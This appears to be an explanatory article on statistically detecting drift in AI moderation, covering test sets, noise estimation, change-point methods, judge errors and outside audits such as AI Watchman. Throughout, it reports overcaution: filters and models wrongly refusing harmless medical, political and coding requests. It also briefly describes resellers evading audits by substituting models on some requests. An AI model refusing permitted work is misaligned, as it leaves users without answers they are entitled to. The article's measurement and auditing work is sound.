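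A fixed test set is a collection of requests that the provider sends repeatedly without changing them. To detect wrong blocks, it should contain only harmless requests, and people should judge which requests are harmless because a safety classifier can't find its own mistakes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, accepted a test question only if no reasonable reviewer would dispute the right answer. The digoxin question would meet a similar standard because a pharmacist would see it as clearly harmless, even though the classifier gives it a borderline score of 0.69.

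The test set should contain a much larger share of borderline requests than ordinary traffic, because small changes affect their outcomes most. If an update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the chance of a block rises from 50% to 69% for a request whose average score equals the threshold, but only from 0.1% to 0.6% for a request three standard deviations below it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses the same effect to detect altered models, with inputs for which two outputs are equally likely.

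A provider can find sensitive requests by running each candidate a few times and checking whether the decision changes. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran a model ten times on 12,032 exam questions, and its score never changed on 5,604 of them. Removing those questions nearly halved the test but kept 89% of the flips caused by one later change to the model.

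A provider measuring drift in a safety filter should include some stable requests. The launch filter on Fable 5 blocked even a question about giraffes. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the outside test that found this, sorted its questions into three bands: clearly harmless subjects such as maths, school and college science close to the sensitive area, and subjects that the filter presumably targets. The overall block rate was 36%, but no single subject had a rate close to that, so a provider should likewise report each band separately.

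It also helps to ask each question in several wordings, because a filter may react to one phrase. Kaplan used six wordings for most questions but treated each set as one question in the statistics, since a model that mishandles one wording will often mishandle the others.

### Running the test every day

The provider should send the requests through the full production path, using an ordinary account and the same instructions, date and routing that a customer would get. A test of the classifier alone would miss refusals by the model and blocks that depend on how the model words its answer. For each try, the provider records whether the service answered, refused, blocked or used a fallback, and records technical failures separately. The provider also needs to monitor the test accounts, because sending questions about poisons from one account all day may trigger account restrictions, and the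 test would then measure the effect of those restrictions.

To measure noise, the provider needs to send each request at least twice a day, and more often if the model's responses are more random. In Larsen's test of harmful prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, a single response at temperature zero had the same label as the majority of five in 98.7% of cases. At a temperature of 1.0, the figure was 90.3%, and using three responses raised it only to 94.8%. The provider should spread the tries over the day because server load varies.

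Every result also needs a record of the model, classifier and instruction versions, thresholds, experiment groups and server that produced it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed one. The paper suggests that an unannounced infrastructure change caused the difference, but chance is at least as plausible, and nobody can tell which without repeated runs or a version log. The server is still worth recording, because when Kaplan ran one unmodified model on several servers, the results varied by up to about 3 percentage points.

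Before looking for drift, the provider should run the unchanged system twice and compare the results. Kaplan did this with 40 model configurations, sampling each twice. At the 5% level, about two of the 40 pairs should differ significantly by chance, and two did. When Kübler and colleagues reran exactly the same test on the same model, 1.3% of the scores flipped. Changing the hardware or serving software, which in theory shouldn't affect the answers, flipped 2.4–2.8%. A provider that sees 2% of decisions flip after updating its server software therefore has little reason to suspect the filter.

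### Separating drift from noise

Suppose the service blocks a request with probability a on Monday and b on Tuesday, and all tries are independent. A Monday try and a Tuesday try disagree if exactly one of them ends in a block, which has probability

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = a + b − 2ab.

Two tries on Monday disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), and two on Tuesday with probability 2b(1 − b). The average of these is

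a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) = a + b − a² − b².

Subtracting this within-day disagreement from the between-day disagreement leaves

a² + b² − 2ab = (a − b)².

The excess is therefore the square of the change in probability, so it is zero when the probability hasn't changed, however noisy the request. If a is 0.1 on Monday and b is 0.4 on Tuesday, tries on different days disagree 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 42% of the time. Tries on the same day disagree 18% of the time on Monday and 48% on Tuesday, or 33% on average, so most of the 42% is noise. The excess is 0.42 − 0.33 = 0.09, and its square root, 0.3, is the size of the change.

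The provider doesn't know a and b, only that it saw k blocks in m tries on a given day. Those tries form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and k(m − k) of the pairs disagree, so an unbiased estimate of the within-day disagreement is

2k(m − k) / (m(m − 1)).

If a request is blocked in four of ten tries, the share of pairs of different tries that disagree is 2 × 4 × 6 / 90, or 53%. Putting the observed 40% block rate into 2q(1 − q) gives only 48%. That shortcut underestimates noise on average because it also pairs each try with itself, and a try can't disagree with itself. The error can look like drift. For example, if a request has a constant 30% chance of a block and is tried ten times a day, disagreement between days would exceed the shortcut's noise estimate by 0.042 on average, which looks like a change of about 20 percentage points in the chance of a block.

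With the correct formula, the excess for a single request will sometimes be negative by chance. The provider should keep these negative values when averaging over the test set, or the average will be too high. The average measures squared changes, so rises and falls don't cancel. If half the requests go from a 30% to a 50% chance of a block and the other half go from 50% to 30%, the overall block rate stays at 40%, but the average excess is 0.04.

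The provider can use a permutation test to check whether an excess could be due to chance. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses one to detect small shifts in models' token probabilities, and the test also works for moderation decisions. For each request, the provider randomly splits the combined Monday and Tuesday decisions into two groups, then recalculates the excess. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large the excess gets when the day makes no difference. A real excess larger than 95% of those values is evidence of drift.

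All this assumes that the probability stays constant within a day. In the earlier example of a staged rollout, the old classifier blocked the digoxin question 2% of the time and the new one 90%. If a quarter of the test accounts have the new classifier, tries from different accounts disagree about 36% of the time, and the provider could mistake the rollout for noise. The provider should calculate within-day disagreement separately for each classifier version, which is another reason to log the version.

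### Newly blocked and newly allowed

The squared measure doesn't show whether the service became stricter or more lenient. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, does. The provider takes one decision per request from before an update and one from after it, then counts the newly blocked requests, n1, and the newly allowed ones, n2. It ignores requests whose decision stayed the same. If the update made no difference, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

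(n1 − n2)² / (n1 + n2),

which exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time when there is no real change.

| Newly blocked | Newly allowed | Net change | Gross change | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | +20 | 40 | 10 |
| 130 | 110 | +20 | 240 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

The first row is strong evidence that the service became stricter, because 40 coin tosses produce 30 or more heads only about one time in 900. The second row has the same net change, but chance could easily explain it. In the third row, the statistic is zero although 60 decisions flipped.

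Kübler and colleagues use an exact version of this test to check whether a change has made a model less accurate, and they argue against judging by the number of flips. Two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B had similar flip rates, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second had become significantly less accurate. They are right about accuracy, but flips in a moderation system affect different people. If thirty nurses lose their answers and thirty chemists get theirs back, the nurses are still worse off.

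Providers therefore need to report the net change, the gross change, and the number of flips when they compare the system with itself. If that comparison produces 55 flips on the same test set, the 60 in the last row are probably mostly noise.

### How many requests it takes

A test set can't show what share of real traffic the service blocks, so the provider also needs a random sample of harmless requests from each period. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p1 to p2 with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs about

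n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

requests per period. For a rise from 0.05% to 0.10%, this is about 47,000. The first sample would contain about 24 blocks and the second about 47.

That is less than 0.5% of a day's traffic on a service with 10 million requests a day, and the software counts the blocks. People need to read only the 70 or so blocked requests to confirm that they were harmless. But this figure can also rise for reasons unrelated to the filter. In the earlier example, exam season doubled the flag rate because more people asked about chemistry and medicine. The fixed test set avoids this problem because its requests stay the same.

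Sensitive subjects need far smaller samples because their block rates are higher. If the filter blocks 5% of harmless medical questions, a provider can detect a doubling of that rate with about 430 questions per period. On a set of borderline requests, detecting a rise in the block rate from 20% to 30% takes about 290 decisions per period.

When a test finds no change, the provider should report how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan calculates this as 2.8 standard errors, from the same 1.96 + 0.84, so halving the size of change a test can miss takes four times as many questions. Kaplan's test of harmful requests had only 35 questions and could reliably detect only shifts of 11 to 23 percentage points or more. If an update newly blocks none of 1,000 randomly chosen harmless requests, it could still newly block up to about 0.3% of all harmless requests, which is 30,000 requests a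 day on the large service.

### Testing a change before release

A provider can replay past traffic through the old and new versions before releasing the new one. For privacy reasons, it can use only conversations from users who agreed to this, or synthetic requests that a language model writes to match the usual mix of topics. Neither fully matches real traffic, because people who agree to share their conversations may ask fewer sensitive questions, and synthetic requests are likely to be tidier than real ones. Longer conversations are hard to replay because each later message responds to an answer that the new model might not have given.

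Shadow deployment avoids most of these problems because the new classifier runs on live traffic without enforcing its decisions. Both classifiers score the same answer, so differences in wording can't make them disagree. Cunningham and colleagues used this method to get their 0.05% flag rate.

Running both classifiers on the same requests can also reduce the number of requests needed. Suppose the old classifier blocks 0.05% of requests, and the new one blocks those plus an equal number of others. Every flip is then a new block. Six flips in the same direction are significant under the exact test, and about 16,000 requests give an 80% chance of seeing at least six. If the two classifiers block entirely different requests, the provider again needs about 47,000.

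A shadow deployment can't show how people will react, for example whether they will rephrase a blocked question and try again. It also works less well for a new main model, which would have to write a second answer to every request.

### Watching for change over time

McNemar's test is designed for a single comparison. A provider that ran it every day at the 5% level would get about 18 false alarms a year.

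A control chart allows for ordinary daily variation by setting limits, usually three standard deviations on either side of the average. For example, if a service never blocks 900 of 1,000 test requests and blocks each of the other 100 half the time, it blocks 50 a day on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so the chart raises an alarm below 35 or above 65. The textbook formula √(np(1 − p)) would give a standard deviation of 6.9 and make the limits too wide, because it treats all 1,000 requests as having the same 5% chance of being blocked. Real services also vary for other reasons, such as which server handles a request, so it is safer to set the limits from several weeks of past results. Chauvin and colleagues, who checked 189 model endpoints every hour for more than four months, scaled their alarm to each endpoint's own past variation.

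Control charts are slow to detect small changes. If the average rises from 50 blocks to 55, the count exceeds 65 on only about 2.3% of days, so the alarm takes 44 days on average. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small excesses:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + blocks today − 52.5).

The value 52.5 is halfway between the old and new averages. After the rise, S grows by about 2.5 a day, so it reaches the alarm threshold of 25 in about ten days. Both methods would give a false alarm less than once every two years on average.

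This is a simple form of change-point detection, which looks for when a series of results starts to behave differently. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring in these terms and points out that the provider may have to rebuild its baseline after detecting a change. Otherwise, a deliberate update would keep setting off the alarm.

A CUSUM works only if the provider has decided in advance what to count. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, developed a method that can choose as it goes along. Each day the monitor bets on a particular kind of change, for example that medical questions are more common among the blocked requests. It then compares the day's data with a calibration sample from before monitoring began. In one version, its wealth M follows

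M(today) = (1 + M(yesterday)) × (1 + return).

The monitor gets one new unit to bet each day. If nothing has changed, its bets break even on average, so its expected wealth after 365 days is 365. Setting the alarm at a wealth of 365 therefore keeps false alarms at least a year apart on average. If a real change brings a steady return of 20% a day, the wealth passes 365 after 23 days.

The guarantee is exact only for a very large calibration sample, but Zhou and colleagues found in their experiments that 30 examples were enough to keep false alarms under control. The method works best on live traffic, where nobody knows what will change next. An alarm may just mean that users have started asking about something new, so the provider still needs its fixed test set to check whether its moderation has changed.

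### False alarms across many categories

An average over all subjects can hide a change in one of them. Kaplan saw this in a preliminary run, where the overall score for seven kinds of behaviour stayed the same while two of them shifted clearly. But checking each subject separately produces more false alarms. With 20 subjects and a 5% risk for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Even the control chart, with a 0.27% risk per subject per day, would give a false alarm about every 19 days across 20 subjects.

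The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted risk by the number of subjects, which here means testing each at 0.25%. This makes small changes harder to detect. Kübler and colleagues propose three tests that combine the evidence:

- The pooled test adds up the flips from all subjects and works best when the change affects many of them.
- The max-drop test takes the subject with the strongest evidence and simulates how strong the evidence in the most extreme subject would be by chance.
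- Fisher's method combines the p-values (a p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme when nothing has changed). It adds up −2 ln p for every subject. Twenty subjects with a p-value of 0.2 each look unremarkable one by one, but together they would be this extreme less than 1% of the time.

The choice of test matters. For one compressed model in the study, the pooled test found nothing unusual, with a p-value of 0.21, while the max-drop test gave 0.014. The max-drop test seems especially useful for safety filters, since an update to a biology classifier should mostly affect biology. A provider that raises an alarm whenever any of the three tests is significant at 5% could have a false-alarm risk of up to 15%. It should set its list of subjects in advance, because regrouping the subjects changes the results of the second and third tests.

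### When the test set gets old

A test set becomes less useful over time. If a retrained classifier gives the digoxin question a score of 0.30 instead of 0.69, the question is no longer borderline, and the next small change will rarely alter the decision on it. Engineers may also fix the exact requests in the test without fixing similar ones, and people start asking about drugs that didn't exist when the set was written.

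OpenAI's older tests of disallowed content had become too easy to show progress, so the company built new ones from difficult cases in production data. The new tests are more informative, but their error rates are a poor estimate of the error rate on everyday traffic because the cases were chosen to be difficult.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing each update on both a persistent set of requests and a fresh one. It measures drift as the churn between consecutive versions, and treats non-zero churn as a reason to inspect the requests whose outcomes changed, not as a failure. The provider also has to compare the answers themselves, because an update can make an answer much less useful without changing the outcome from "answered".

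The provider has to run both the old and new versions on the fresh set of requests. If it compares the new version's result with an old result on different requests, it can't separate a change in the service from a change in the requests. The provider could keep the series of measurements continuous by replacing a tenth of the set every few months and running the outgoing and incoming requests side by side for a while. Figures from separate reports don't form a continuous series. OpenAI notes in its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of earlier models and may differ slightly from those published at launch.

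### Errors of automatic judges

Software can count blocks and fallbacks exactly because they leave a signal in the log. Refusals are ordinary text, so providers usually have another language model, the judge, label them, and the result depends partly on which judge they use. When Larsen changed the judge but kept the same responses from Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts with flips fell from 32% to 27%. A provider that upgrades its judge could therefore see drift in a service that hasn't changed. It should log the judge's version and have the new judge relabel some old responses before switching.

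Judges also distort the rate itself. Suppose a judge recognises 95% of refusals and correctly labels 98% of the other replies. If the model refuses 2% of requests, the judge reports 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.02, or about 3.9%, and slightly more than half of those are mistakes. If refusals double to 4%, the reported rate rises only to 5.7%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction for this:

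true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, sensitivity is 95% and specificity is 98%, and the formula turns 3.9% back into 2%. The provider has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from replies that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their confidence interval.

It is less clear whether a provider needs the correction just to compare two versions. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after the change. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that these biases can differ a lot between models. On biology questions, one judge was almost useless for grading Gemma 3 12B but noticeably better for Qwen 2.5 7B. Correcting both models' scores with the same estimate of the judge's errors can even make the better model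 appear worse with high confidence.

Successive versions of the same model are probably more alike than the two different models Fiedler compared, but an update can still change how a model words its answers. If the new version adds more warnings and the judge mistakes some of them for refusals, the judge's specificity might fall from 98% to 96%. The reported refusal rate would then rise from 3.9% to 5.8%, although the model still refuses 2% of requests. If the provider kept using the old specificity, the formula would give 4.1%.

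Fiedler therefore recommends checking the judge separately on each model. A simpler safeguard, for a test set of a thousand requests, is to have people read every reply whose label flipped, as Kadadekar did. This doesn't catch flips that the judge missed, so they should also read a random sample of the other replies.

### What providers have published

No major provider appears to publish regular results from a fixed test set, or the numbers of newly blocked and newly allowed requests after an update. Anthropic came closest when it changed Fable 5's biology filter in August and published the date and the net reduction of about 85%. It also reports how often new models refuse harmless requests, and placed Opus 5 among the recent models that do so least. However, that result describes the model at release, not how the service changes from week to week.

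OpenAI reported that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and acknowledged that they can cause friction for harmless users. The tenfold figure doesn't measure that friction, and blocks of harmless requests could have doubled or risen twentyfold. Running the same set of harmless requests before and after the change would have measured the increase.

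## Detecting drift from outside

Users and researchers can't read a provider's logs, but they can repeatedly send the same harmless requests to a service and compare the outcomes. AI Watchman, a public monitoring system, does this for moderation. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) ran it on models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek in the summer of 2025, as they describe in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*.

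### How AI Watchman works

To collect harmless texts on contested subjects, the researchers took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, added 20 that Chinese censors heavily restrict, and gathered up to ten Wikipedia pages for each. The collection has 3,121 different pages, but a full run has 3,774 items because some pages belong to several topics. For each item, the models received the words "repeat after me:" followed by the text of the page, always in the same version. OpenAI's free moderation model, which only scores text, received the page alone.

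Asking a model to repeat a text lets researchers control exactly what it has to write. But few users ask for this, and a model may decline for reasons unrelated to the text's subject, such as length or copyright.

The moderation model scored the pages every week. The chat models received them every two weeks because a round took about ten days. Software identified refusals by searching the replies for phrases such as "I can't repeat". It also counted error messages as refusals, so the refusal rates include some blocks by filters.

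| System | Average refusal rate | Pages sometimes answered and sometimes refused | Share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 173 | 5.55% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 2.4% | 92 | 2.95% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 62 | 1.99% |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 7 | 0.22% |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 3 | 0.10% |

(The paper's appendix gives 3.6%, 4.9% and 5.1% for three GPT-4.1 runs, which is hard to square with an average of 3.9%.)

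DeepSeek refused about 31% of the items on sensitive Chinese topics, but it made the same decision in every run for nearly every page. GPT-5 was more lenient and less stable. It refused at most 44 items in any of its three runs, but 62 pages got mixed results, so most of the pages it ever refused were allowed in at least one other run.

GPT-5's low refusal rate is partly due to how the researchers counted refusals. They didn't count replies that summarised the page or left out the graphic parts, and GPT-5 often gave such replies.

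The 92 mixed pages for the moderation model probably come from a change of version. The model flagged 89 or 90 items in every complete run in 2025, but an older version, whose results the researchers dated to July 2024, flagged only 12. This is the clearest drift in the data because the number of flags rose about sevenfold on identical texts. One of the flagged texts was a biographical passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

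### Two sudden rises

Dai and colleagues single out two changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. In one, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60% between August 18 and September 1, 2025. GPT-5 and the moderation model showed no similar rise. The researchers suggested that OpenAI might have been responding to outside pressure during the war in Gaza.

In the run dated September 2, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%. It now refused the pages "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", citing medical instructions and dosages. About a week later, GPT-4.1's rate on abortion reached 30%. On September 3, Texas legislators passed a bill that lets private individuals sue distributors of abortion medication.

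These percentages come from very few pages. A topic has at most ten, so GPT-5's 20% represents the two pages just named, and the Israel rise amounts to four pages at most. If four pages went from answered to refused and none went the other way, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1/8, the chance that four coin tosses all land the same way. The August 18 run covered only 2,650 of the 3,774 items, so the starting figure of 20% may come from even fewer pages. The steepest rises among 421 topics are also likely to include some that chance has exaggerated.

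GPT-5's rise could be noise too. Topics average about nine pages. If the 62 pages with mixed results were scattered at random, about six of the 421 topics would contain two or more of them. Not all of these topics would get both refusals in the same run, but a jump from 0% to 20% somewhere in the data isn't surprising.

### The 100-fold reruns

Each run sent each page only once, so the researchers followed up by sending four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each.

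| Page | Result in the regular runs | Explicit refusals in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused before | 75 |
| Skilled worker (for comparison) | Not refused | 0 |

In the other 12 tries with "Abortion", GPT-4.1 didn't refuse openly but still failed to repeat the page.

The refusals on these pages were not rare accidents. The reruns also show how much a single try can miss. "Anti-abortion movements" had counted as an answered page, but GPT-4.1 refused it three times out of four.

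The reruns are weaker evidence of a change, because nobody had sent the pages 100 times before the rise. Still, if the chance of a refusal had been 75% all along, "Anti-abortion movements" would have got through three runs in a row only about 1.6% of the time. This indirectly supports the researchers' conclusion that refusals related to abortion probably increased. But they report no reruns on GPT-5, whose rise came closest to the vote in Texas, and none for the Israel pages.

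A change in how the researchers handled long texts makes refusal rates from July and September hard to compare. GPT-4.1 cited length in 69.8% of its refusals, against 5.2% for GPT-5, although it also repeated hundreds of texts longer than one it had refused as too long. From August 15, the researchers cut pages refused for length to the first 19,000 characters, about the median length, and tried again. These pages now counted as refused only if the second attempt also failed. If GPT-4.1 refused a page half the time, always citing length, and shortening the page made no difference, the page would have counted as refused in 50% of runs before the change and 25% afterwards. Both sudden rises came after the change, so it can't explain them.

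Chauvin and colleagues, who were tracking GPT-4.1 that August, provide a partial check from outside the project. They found no change on any of the 19 OpenAI endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) they monitored. GPT-4.1 writes its own refusals, so a real rise in them should come from a change in the model or its hidden instructions, both of which their method is designed to detect. However, they set a high detection threshold to avoid false positives, so they could have missed a small change. The cause could also be AI Watchman's list of refusal phrases, which needed regular updates. Each added phrase can raise the count even if the model behaves as before. The evidence that OpenAI changed GPT-4.1 is therefore mixed.

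### Caution, newer data and cost

Even a real rise wouldn't show a political cause. Abortion and Israel are in the news most weeks, so a rise will usually coincide with some event. Each reply is also dated by when its batch finished, which may be days after the model wrote it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns could be "artifacts of nondeterminism or other system updates" and that they lack the evidence to link the patterns to political pressure.

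One of the researchers returned to both cases a year later. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) write that GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel "may have" substantially increased, a weaker claim than in the original paper. They add that GPT-5's refusals on abortion went back to their earlier level after a week, which is consistent with either a brief experiment at OpenAI or noise. Their examples from AI Watchman still date from August and September 2025.

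Metaxa and Engler now recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times, which is enough to detect large changes on a single page but not small ones. With 20 tries before a change and 20 after, a refusal rate near 50% has to move by about 31 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

One run cost about $10 for DeepSeek in both languages, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150–210 for GPT-5, so running all three weekly would cost $11,180–14,300 a year. Trying each page 15 to 25 times per run would raise that to roughly $170,000–360,000. It would be cheaper to send every page once and repeat only those whose decision has changed. Trying 200 changed pages 20 more times each would take 4,000 requests, about as many as one ordinary run. This plan would still miss a page like "Anti-abortion movements" if it happened to get through on its single try, so the auditor should also repeat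 a random sample of the unchanged pages.

### Earlier audits of changing services

Perspective API is a commercial service that scores text for toxicity, and researchers have used it to compare language models. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that the API's scores had changed significantly over time, apparently without formal notice to users. The same model could therefore look more or less toxic depending on when researchers scored its output. Researchers can avoid this error by keeping the original texts and rescoring them all on the same day.

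*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of a changing chatbot, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much more accurate. According to *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*, a summary of the study, GPT-4's share of helpful replies to sensitive questions fell to 5%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 2% to 8%.

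Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed. They found that every number in the test was prime, according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023). The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so the decline disappeared on 500 composite numbers. In AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they also pointed out that the study compared two versions that OpenAI offered separately under their own dates. It therefore showed how the two labelled versions differed, not that either had changed without notice.

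The criticism is convincing for mathematical ability but matters less for moderation, where the change in behaviour itself affects the user. A nurse whose question GPT-4 answered in March and refused in June is worse off even if the model is as capable as before. Auditors can still learn from the prime-number test. If they send only harmless requests, they can find out that a service blocks more of them, but not whether its filter has become worse at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones or stricter about both.

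A later study, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), sampled much more often, querying 12 models with more than 12,000 questions on a near-daily schedule from July to November 2024. Its data are public. Daily runs can show whether a jump lasts one day or three weeks, but runs two weeks apart, as in AI Watchman, usually can't.

### Testing whether the model is the same

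A different kind of audit looks for any change in the model, whether or not it affects refusals. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a comparison of two collections of replies to the same prompts, for example from a trusted copy of a model and from a company that claims to serve it. The auditor scores how closely pairs of replies match, token by token, and calculates

D = (average match within the first collection) + (average match within the second) − 2 × (average match between them).

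If both collections come from the same model, replies match about as often between collections as within them, so D is about zero. For a single yes-or-no decision, where the probability of blocking is a in one collection and b in the other, D is 2(a − b)². This is twice the excess used to separate drift from noise in a provider's own tests.

Chauvin and colleagues estimate that comparing long replies every hour costs $146 a year for one endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. Their own method costs $0.14 because it sends only the letter "x" and reads the probabilities of the reply's first token. On 189 endpoints, it found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two replied that they couldn't share details, and two didn't reply.

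Most services don't reveal token probabilities; only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* therefore uses only the text of the reply. The auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that don't always produce the same first token. For these prompts, the most likely first tokens are nearly tied, so even tiny changes in the model affect the output. Five such prompts, sent three times a day, revealed eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints in 23 days. A public changelog confirmed that one of these changes occurred when the provider Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to another.

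In 2025 and 2026, much of this research turned to companies that secretly serve a cheaper model than the one the customer pays for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes ways to evade an audit, such as substituting the model on only a random share of requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the 2024 test to three unofficial resellers and found, for example, that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave statistically different answers from OpenAI's. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026) also estimates what share of requests goes to the substitute, which could help an outsider recognise a staged rollout.

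For moderation, these tests mainly help to rule out causes. If a service starts blocking the digoxin question and a test finds no change in the model, the cause is more likely to be a filter, a threshold or some hidden input, because a test prompt like "x" should never trigger a safety filter. But passing the test doesn't prove that the service is unchanged. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that flagged a substituted model 78% of the time but a small change in temperature only 8% of the time. Low sensitivity to temperature is sensible for catching fraud, but a change in temperature also alters how often a model refuses a borderline question.

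### What app users see

Most audits send requests directly to a model through the programming interface (API) for developers. The nurse uses an app, which adds its own instructions, memory, filters and routing. Metaxa and Engler stress that these additions can make a service behave differently from the advertised model.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that three changes had made answers worse in Claude Code but had not affected the API. One change, made on March 4, lowered the model's default reasoning effort, and Anthropic reversed it on April 7 after complaints. An auditor who tested the same models through the API in March would have found nothing wrong. A similar problem arose for moderation in September 2025, when OpenAI was testing a safety router in ChatGPT that passed some messages to another model. AI Watchman was running at about that time, but it sent its requests to named models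 through the API, so it couldn't show which messages the app was rerouting.

AI Watchman includes an "emulated ChatGPT", which counts a page as refused if either the moderation model or the GPT model stops it. This is a reasonable guess based on earlier research, but it leaves out memory, routing and ChatGPT's own instructions. ChatGPT may also use different filters or thresholds from the moderation model that OpenAI offers developers.

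Counting refusals does not reveal every safeguard. For example, an auditor would have had to compare answer quality to notice Anthropic's hidden safeguard on Fable 5.

API audits are still useful because a refusal trained into a model can reach every product built on it, a risk that the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) describes. If GPT-4.1 refuses a page through the API, an app that uses GPT-4.1 will probably refuse it too. If the API accepts the page, that is weaker evidence that the app will, because the app may have its own filter. To check, an auditor has to test the app itself from several ordinary accounts, with memory turned off in some of them.

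### Complaints about Claude Opus 4.7

When nobody tests a service regularly, complaints are often the only record of a change. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Programmers soon complained that ordinary work was being blocked. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* cites more than 30 reports in April on GitHub, where developers post problems with Claude Code, and describes a steep rise since October 2025. The blocked work included routine software conversations, structural biology and cybersecurity teaching material.

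The number of complaints depends on three things:

complaints = requests × share wrongly blocked × share of wrong blocks that someone reports.

Suppose Claude Code handled three times as many requests in April as in October, and users were twice as likely to report a block because they had seen others do so. Complaints would then rise sixfold even if the filter hadn't changed. SC Media gives no usage figures, so readers can't tell how much of the rise came from growth in usage. A count of 30 is also small enough to vary widely by chance, often anywhere from 19 to 41 if 30 is the expected count.

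The count also can't show how common the blocks were. There were about 3,000 wrong blocks if users reported one in 100, and about 300,000 if they reported one in 10,000. One thread about these blocks on the forum of Cursor, a code editor that offers Claude models, appears to have drawn 28 replies and 6,558 views. Many of those viewers may have had the same problem and said nothing, but others were probably curious.

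The people who complain on GitHub are mostly programmers. A hospital nurse would be more likely to tell the IT department or give up, so a biology filter could cause far more trouble than a coding filter and still produce fewer complaints there.

April's count may also include complaints from before Opus 4.7 was released on the 16th. Users were already unhappy for other reasons, including problems in Claude Code that Anthropic didn't fix until April 20. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions another theory, that people notice more flaws as they get used to a tool. This could explain a general sense of decline, but not an error message that cites the usage policy.

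The content of the reports is better evidence than their number. In *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, someone who seems to be on Cursor's staff attributes the errors to Anthropic's moderation, describing the filters as "noticeably stricter" than those on Opus 4.6, with many false positives on legitimate code. Cursor passes on requests from many customers, so its staff can see patterns that a single user can't. This reply and the timing of the reports make it likely that the new model's filters wrongly blocked more coding requests, though how many more is unknown.

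In *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), another Cursor user reported that requests such as "Change this flag from true to false" were blocked, and that the blocks became more frequent when the user repeated the same prompt. This could be drift, or the input may have grown with each attempt because the user stayed in one conversation. The user also calls the model both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7.

An outsider could settle such a case by sending the same prompt and file 20 times each to Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, starting a new conversation each time. If the older model answered every time and the newer one blocked half the requests, the difference would be far too large to be due to chance, regardless of how many people had complained.

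## What unpredictable decisions cost users

When the service wrongly blocks the digoxin question, the nurse has to find the answer elsewhere, which might take five minutes with the hospital's drug handbook. The nurse would soon learn to open the handbook straight away if the service always blocked the question. When it blocks the question only on some days, the nurse also loses time asking the chatbot first, perhaps asking again, and wondering what was wrong with the question.

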